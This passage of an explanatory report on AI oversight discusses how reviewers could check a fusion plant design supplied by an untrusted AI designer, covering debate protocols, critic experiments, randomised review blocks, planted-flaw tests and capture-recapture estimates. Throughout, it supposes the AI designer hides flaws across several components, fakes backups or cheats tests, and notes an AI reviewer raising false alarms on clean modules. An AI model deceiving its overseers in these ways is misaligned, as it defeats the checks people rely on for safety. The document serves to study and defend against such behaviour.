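| The plant is safe only if all 25 components are safe | 25 |
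| Two of three barriers are enough to hold the tritium | 1.5 |
| Any one of three barriers is enough | 1 |

With the first argument, an estimator could deny a true claim that the plant is safe while being only slightly wrong about each component. It could claim that exactly one of the 25 components is unsafe and that each is equally likely to be unsafe. If so, the plant would certainly be unsafe, yet the prover could show only that each component's estimated probability of being safe was 4 percentage points too low.

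The last two arguments are more stable because one mistake can't overturn them. Stability also accounts for barriers that fail together. If three barriers each have a 5% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is about 0.01%. A ρ of 1 doesn't assume independence, so it guarantees only that the chance is at most 5%. Using this higher figure is sensible when an untrusted designer chose the barriers.

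A designer that wants approval under such a rule therefore has a reason to include real backups and wide margins, but also a reason to pretend that backups exist. The reviewers must establish for themselves that any one barrier is enough, because the protocol starts from an agreed account of how the sub-claims combine.

This kind of proof is poorly suited to choosing blocks, because the claim "no dangerous combination is split between blocks" is true only if every split combination is safe. With blocks of five, the example plant has 250 split pairs, so ρ is 250 even if triples are ignored. A critic can still be very useful for disproving the claim, because it only has to name one dangerous split pair, which the reviewers can then check with a calculation.

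### A protocol that penalises fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the rules. After the prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, the critic can object that the breakdown is too fragile, and the prover loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter more. The critic doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false.

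They give the example of an AI that claims most published papers support its statistical method. If it says two thirds do when there is actually no majority, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supporting don't support it, so checking one of these at random has at least a 1-in-4 chance of catching the lie. If it says 50 of 99 do, a single mistake would change the result, so the critic can object.

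In each round, a critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing to follow a false claim, so the chance over d rounds is at least (1/ρ)^d. The table shows the results for two rounds.

| Breakdown in each round | Final claims in total | Chance of catching a lie per debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 papers, two thirds said to agree | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 25 components, all must be safe | 625 | 1 in 625 | about 1,870 |

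For the papers, debate saves an enormous amount of work. For the components, it would be quicker to check all 625 claims.

Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Some plant checks are formulas that everyone can inspect, so they might escape this limit, but nobody has shown how much that would help.

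### Experiments with a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, in which one model answers a question, a critic may agree or disagree, and a model weaker than the critic judges the answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The last column gives the change in the judge's score, in percentage points, when the critic is added. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

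| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critic and judge in each pair came from the same developer, so the experiment did not test mixing developers.

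Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Reviewers could therefore start with one written critique of each proposed grouping. Before relying on these critiques, they should test whether the critic finds more known flaws than they do, because a weak trusted model might not.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters may reveal unwanted information in the transcript. A transcript of a debate about the blocks would show an untrusted designer which combinations worry the reviewers, so the reviewers should keep it from the designer at least until the last design freeze.

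*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models that really disagree try to work out the truth together. This method could suit two assistants with different lists of links, but it depends on both aiming for the right answer.

### Whether the problem can be divided at all

Wentworth doubts that people can divide problems well, with or without AI. He gives the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both mean well, but Wentworth would expect a much better contract from an owner who was also a lawyer. Plant reviewers and their assistant are in a similar position, because the reviewers know which harms matter and the assistant may know more about how the parts interact.

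He also points to an experiment by Ought, a research organisation that studied whether people could solve hard problems in small, self-contained pieces. In late 2018, it had 103 programmers work in relay on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before passing notes and code to the next person. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed to find a bug in a single line of code.

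The organisers cautioned that the players were inexperienced and that the exercise had not been rigorously compared with people working alone. One commenter had predicted that ten minutes would be too short and said he would have been much more hopeful about 30, while plant reviewers would have weeks. A participant recalled making the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. Ought later built software for dividing tasks into a tree of separate questions.

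Other critics argued that copies of one AI would work together better than people in an office, because they share the same aims and can all use a method once someone has worked it out. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 well-meaning people still had plenty of coordination problems. Someone with experience of hardware projects partly agreed, saying that on a team of ten, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm.

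Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, such as work on a production line, but he objects to relying on division for every problem. Checking a finished plant is easier to divide than designing one, since many components can be tested against a written limit. Still, the hardware example is a good reason to let blocks overlap and to keep some reviewers who know the whole plant.

### Asking an AI what to ask

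An assistant could also suggest what the reviewers should worry about. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the process is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and listening to them argue wouldn't help much. He could test the powder, but he would be handling explosives on instructions from an AI he doesn't trust.

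One reader asked whether people could ask the AI if sharing the fusion generator's plans was a good idea, but pointed out that even the right question is useless if nobody can evaluate the answer. Wentworth agreed that this was one of several problems, and added that following malicious advice just once could do damage that later checks can't repair.

Plant reviewers know far more than the lord does and can check many answers against physics. If two assistants disagree about whether a combination is dangerous, the reviewers can test both predictions, as they would if two review teams disagreed. Testing works less well for a danger that takes 20 years to appear or depends on physics the reviewers don't know.

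Reviewers also need a way to choose the assistants. Wentworth notes that people outside a field have trouble telling good experts from bad ones. Reviewers could ask each candidate to divide an older plant's component list into blocks, then count how many of the plant's known system interactions fall within a single block. They should use unpublished cases, because the models' training data may include the famous ones. A good score would be evidence of skill, but a dishonest assistant could score well and still deliberately put one component in the wrong block when dividing the real plant.

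## Combining the defences and deciding when review is finished

The reviewers of the example plant don't have the resources to apply every defence at full strength. They have to decide what to do first, how to allocate a fixed number of reviews, and when they know enough to accept or refuse the design.

### The working order

1. While the plant is only an outline of 25 components, the reviewers write the interface limits. They also write down what would make them refuse the design, because refusing gets harder as people spend money on the plant.
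2. The designer completes the details, and the reviewers freeze the files.
3. The reviewers rebuild the list of components and links from the construction files.
4. They calculate every flow that has a limit.
5. Separate teams follow tritium and the other main hazards through the whole plant.
6. After a public draw, other teams review randomly chosen blocks.
7. The reviewers accept the design, widen the search or refuse. A repaired design goes back to step 2.

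Steps 3 and 4 come early because they are fairly cheap. Finding an unlisted compressor, or a heat exchanger that leaks far more than its limit, is enough to send the design back before anyone pays for deep reviews.

### Four ways to spend 30 reviews

Suppose the budget covers 30 reviews of five components each, enough to go through the plant six times. Suppose also that each review has a 50% chance of recognising a flaw that lies wholly inside its block, and that the teams' misses are independent. That rate is probably optimistic for a well-hidden flaw but reasonable for an honest mistake. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average.

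| How the reviewers draw the blocks | Pair inside one module | Pair across modules | Triple across modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's modules, six times | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Six orthogonal divisions, fixed in advance | 50% | 50% | 0% if the designer chose it to escape them |
| Six independent random divisions | 41% | 41% | 6% |
| Six orthogonal divisions, with components assigned at random after the design freeze | 50% | 50% | 6.5% |

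Each plan allows 300 reviews, each covering one pair. The first plan uses them all on the 50 pairs inside the designer's modules, so six teams review each pair. The chance that all six miss a flaw is 0.5⁶, or about 2%.

With the orthogonal grid, reviewers look at every pair once, so the chance of detection is 50% for any pair. The 30 blocks contain 300 of the 2,300 triples. A designer that knows the grid in advance will use one of the 2,000 triples that no block contains.

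In a random division, a given pair shares a block one time in six, so each division has a 1-in-12 chance of exposing the flaw. Over six divisions, the chance is 1 − (11/12)⁶, or 41%. This is less than 50% because some pairs share a block several times and others never do. A given triple shares a block one time in 46, so the same calculation gives 1 − (91/92)⁶, or 6%.

The last plan still reviews every pair once, but the designer can't know which triples the blocks will contain. Any triple has a 300-in-2,300 chance of landing in a block, or about 13%, and half of that is 6.5%. The shuffle has to mix components across the whole plant, though. If the reviewers kept the designer's modules as the rows of the grid and shuffled only within each row, a triple with two components in one module and the third in another could never share a block, and the designer would use one of those triples.

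The last plan is much worse than the first at finding flaws inside a module, where most honest mistakes probably are. The reviewers could replace one of its six divisions with a single pass through the designer's modules. That would raise the chance of finding a flaw in a pair inside a module from 50% to 71%, but lower the chance to 42% for a pair across modules and 5% for a triple across modules.

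Triples matter more when a flaw may have been planted than when it is an honest mistake. Kacker and Kuhn report in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that most software interaction faults involve one or two variables, and that no reported failure has involved more than six. A variable isn't a component, but the pattern suggests that pairs deserve most of the effort when mistakes are honest. An untrusted designer, however, can choose to spread a flaw across three components. With the invented points from the inspection game, a flaw was worth planting if the chance of discovery was below 25%, so the last plan would deter a two-component flaw but not a three-component one.

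### What a hazard review and a written limit add

The tritium leak involves three components, so even the best plan in the table finds it only 6.5% of the time. The team that follows tritium reviews a block of ten components that includes all three, and it has a 50% chance of finding the leak in a single review.

The larger block contains 45 pairs, nearly as many as a whole division of the plant, so reviewing it should take about as much work as reviewing five small blocks. If the reviewers drop one of the six random divisions to make time for it, their chance of finding the leak rises to 53%. For a flaw away from the tritium route, the chance falls from 50% to 42% if it involves two components, and from 6.5% to 5.4% if it involves three. The exchange would be worthwhile for the leak even if the larger block halved the detection rate, since the chance of finding it would still be 29%. But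 the team exists only because somebody thought of tritium, and it doesn't help find a flaw that combines the coils, quench protection and electrical distribution.

A written limit of 0.8 milligrams a day changes the result again, because a team can then recognise the leak as a violation by checking the heat exchanger alone. Every division puts the heat exchanger in some block, so six teams check it. The chance that at least one catches the leak is 98%, even if all six use the designer's modules. To write the limit, someone still had to think of tritium crossing the heat exchanger, but not of its whole route to the ventilation.

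The 98% figure relies heavily on independent misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

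where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5, but the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models.

By the same formula, six plant reviewers would be worth two or three independent ones, which would cut the 98% to between 75% and 88%. This is a rough guide, since neither experiment involved engineering. The 50% for a pair in the orthogonal plans doesn't change, because only one team looks at each pair.

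Mixing reviewers from different developers helps only partly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in AI code review, without an outside specification, even varied reviewers compare code with code instead of with what people wanted. The interface limits give plant reviewers such a specification.

### Planting known flaws

So far the 50% has been an assumption. To measure the real rate, a separate team can plant flaws in copies of the design and count how many the reviewers find. The team should publish a hash of its list of flaws before the review starts and reveal the list afterwards. Everyone can then tell the team's flaws from the designer's, and the builders can use the original files.

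Reviewers can miss most of the errors in such tests. *Keep calm and carry on* describes one in which hundreds of reviewers for the medical journal BMJ read papers with nine major planted errors and found about three on average. In a similar test cited in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and tested twelve AI review systems on them. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Assuming a 50% detection rate for both in a plant review would greatly overestimate Gemini 3.1 Pro.

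Zubeldia and colleagues inserted four types of error at three levels of severity, with only four errors in each copy to keep the papers realistic. They also included clean copies to measure false alarms. Power plant reviewers could do the same, with separate scores for flaws in one component, flaws across two or three, and missing parts. Twenty flaws of each kind would be a reasonable start. A team that detects 50% of flaws on average would find 15 or more of the 20 only 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the team's real rate is higher than 50%.

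The planted flaws must also be new to the reviewers. In the chip project described by Park and colleagues, AI agents planted 402 flaws in supporting software and reworked their tests until they caught every one. When a program made 399 random changes to three parts of the chip itself, the existing tests caught only 76%, although some of the changes did not affect what the chip did. An agent then wrote new tests to fill the gaps, which raised the share caught in one part from 48% to 74% on a fresh set of random changes. Reviewers can therefore practise on one set of planted flaws, but they need another to measure the result.

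### Estimating how many flaws remain

Reviewers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain in the design. In an exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 original ones. If the original faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers have found 73% of those too, so there were 219 / 0.73 = 300 original faults and 81 remain.

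*Capture-recapture* does this without planting anything. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For a plant, two teams review the same frozen design without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 24 flaws and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws:

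24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

The two lists contain 32 different flaws, so about eight remain. A version by the statistician Chapman corrects for small numbers:

(24 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 39.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust capture-recapture estimates from only two reviewers. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated software inspections under 48 sets of conditions and compared six estimators. Chapman's was the best guide to whether a second inspection was worthwhile, and using it was better than never inspecting twice. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and the estimates are much too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates were too low, because software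 inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions.

An untrusted designer makes this problem worse by trying to create flaws that no team will recognise. If the plant contains ten such flaws in addition to 40 others, the teams still report 24 and 20 flaws, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 40 when the true number is 50. Reviewers therefore have good reason to keep looking when the estimate is high, but a low estimate doesn't justify ending the review.

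### Accepting, widening and refusing

A review that finds no flaws may be very weak evidence that there are none. Suppose the reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the designer has hidden one flaw, and the last plan in the table finds nothing. Their estimate should fall to 5.3% if the flaw would involve two components, but only to 9.4% if it would involve three. It should fall to 0.2% if the flaw would break a written limit that six independent teams had checked. The decision to accept the design should therefore depend mostly on what the reviewers have confirmed for themselves.

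The thresholds below are judgements, and reviewers should fix their own before the review starts.

| | Accept | Widen the search | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface limits | The reviewers' own calculations meet every limit | A result depends on a figure that only the designer supplied | The design can't meet a limit on a serious hazard |
| Unfamiliar parts | Teams can predict how every safety-relevant part behaves | Two teams describe a part differently | A dangerous part has no explanation by the deadline |
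| Planted flaws | The reviewers find at least 15 of 20 of each kind | They miss more than five of one kind | New teams and tools don't improve the score |
| Real flaws | A full round on the final files finds nothing serious | A round finds one serious flaw | A flaw looks deliberate, and nobody can afford to examine the whole plant |

To accept the design, the reviewers need the first result in every row. One result from the last column is enough to refuse it.

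After reviewers find a fault, they may have to widen the search to parts of a different design, as happened at JT-60SA, a fusion experiment in Japan. In March 2021 engineers were testing one of its magnet coils at high voltage when a short circuit melted spots on the coil's electrical joints, and helium leaked into the cryostat. *Integrated Commissioning Status on 09.07.2021* (JT-60SA, 2021) attributes the fault to poor insulation where a sensor cable came out of a joint. The cable was there to detect quenches, so part of the magnet's protection had created the weak point. The project decided to reinforce joints of both similar and different design. Davis (2022), in *Status Update*, reports that the project reinforced 84 joints and that the exact failure mechanism was still unknown. With the cause uncertain, reinforcing only the similar joints would have been risky.

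Reviewers can refuse a design without proving that it is dangerous. In March 2020, Oklo applied to build a small reactor called Aurora. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, planned to spend five months settling four basic questions, including which accident was the worst credible one. Almost two years later, two were still open, and the NRC denied the application. According to the NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), Oklo's reports contained concepts instead of repeatable methods. Oklo was free to apply again with more information. GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022), a notice from a US nuclear innovation programme, notes that the NRC had made no safety findings.

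An AI designer is unlikely to run out of answers and could reply to every question within minutes and at great length, so reviewers shouldn't judge progress by the number of replies. They should close a question only if they can reproduce the answer, and limit the AI's attempts at each question.

### Signs that a review is failing

A reviewer who objects to everything doesn't help distinguish flawed designs from sound ones. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), an AI model reported security flaws in all five chip modules that had none, often because it treated the absence of an optional protection as a flaw. In a plant review, clean copies would expose this tendency before false alarms used up the budget.

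A check that never fails is also suspicious. One of the tests that Park and colleagues measured caught none of the 33 random changes that reached it. Their workflow guards against this with a *negative control*, an input that the check must reject. Plant reviewers could run their tritium calculation on a heat exchanger with a known leak. If the calculation doesn't flag the leak, they can't rely on its earlier passes.

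Complete agreement between AI reviewers can be misleading too. When all nine models in Kohli's experiment gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally good independent judges. If every team reports the same easy flaws and none reports the harder planted ones, adding another similar team will probably not help.

The reviewers should also worry if serious flaws keep turning up at the same rate in every round. The design may be too poor to repair piece by piece, or each repair may be adding new flaws. More repairs won't help in either case, so the reviewers should reject the design or ask for a simpler one.

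### Building and testing in stages

Reviewers can accept a design one stage at a time. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes a licensing plan for ITER with *hold points*, steps the project can't take without the regulator's approval. At each one, the project updates its safety report with what it has learned. The first operating phase will use hydrogen and deuterium plasmas, according to ITER's *Press conference*, and tritium will follow in 2039, four years after the main deuterium experiments begin.

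Hold points are best set early. Perrier notes that the French regulator set the one on welding the vacuum vessel in November 2013, more than eight years before the project hoped to pass it. By the time the project was ready to weld, a refusal would cost a great deal, and introducing a new hold point would have been much harder.

Tests at each stage can find only the dangers present at that stage. ITER plans to cool a few of its large coils and test them before installation, at up to half their normal current. Engineers will keep the voltage too low for an electrical arc to form in any gas. This makes the tests simpler and safer, but they would probably miss an insulation flaw like the one in JT-60SA. Staged tests can also miss software designed to cheat tests, like Volkswagen's, and flaws that take years to appear.

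An early test is unusually informative for the tritium leak because the leak is proportional to the square root of the tritium pressure. If the operators start the example plant with one ten-thousandth of the normal tritium pressure in the coolant, the leak falls only a hundredfold, from 150 to 1.5 milligrams a day. That is below DEMO's limit of about 2 milligrams for total emissions but nearly twice the limit for the heat exchanger. A monitor on the steam side could therefore reveal the flaw before the plant released a dangerous amount. At very low pressures the leak may fall faster than the formula predicts, so the operators should raise the pressure in small steps and measure the leak at each one.
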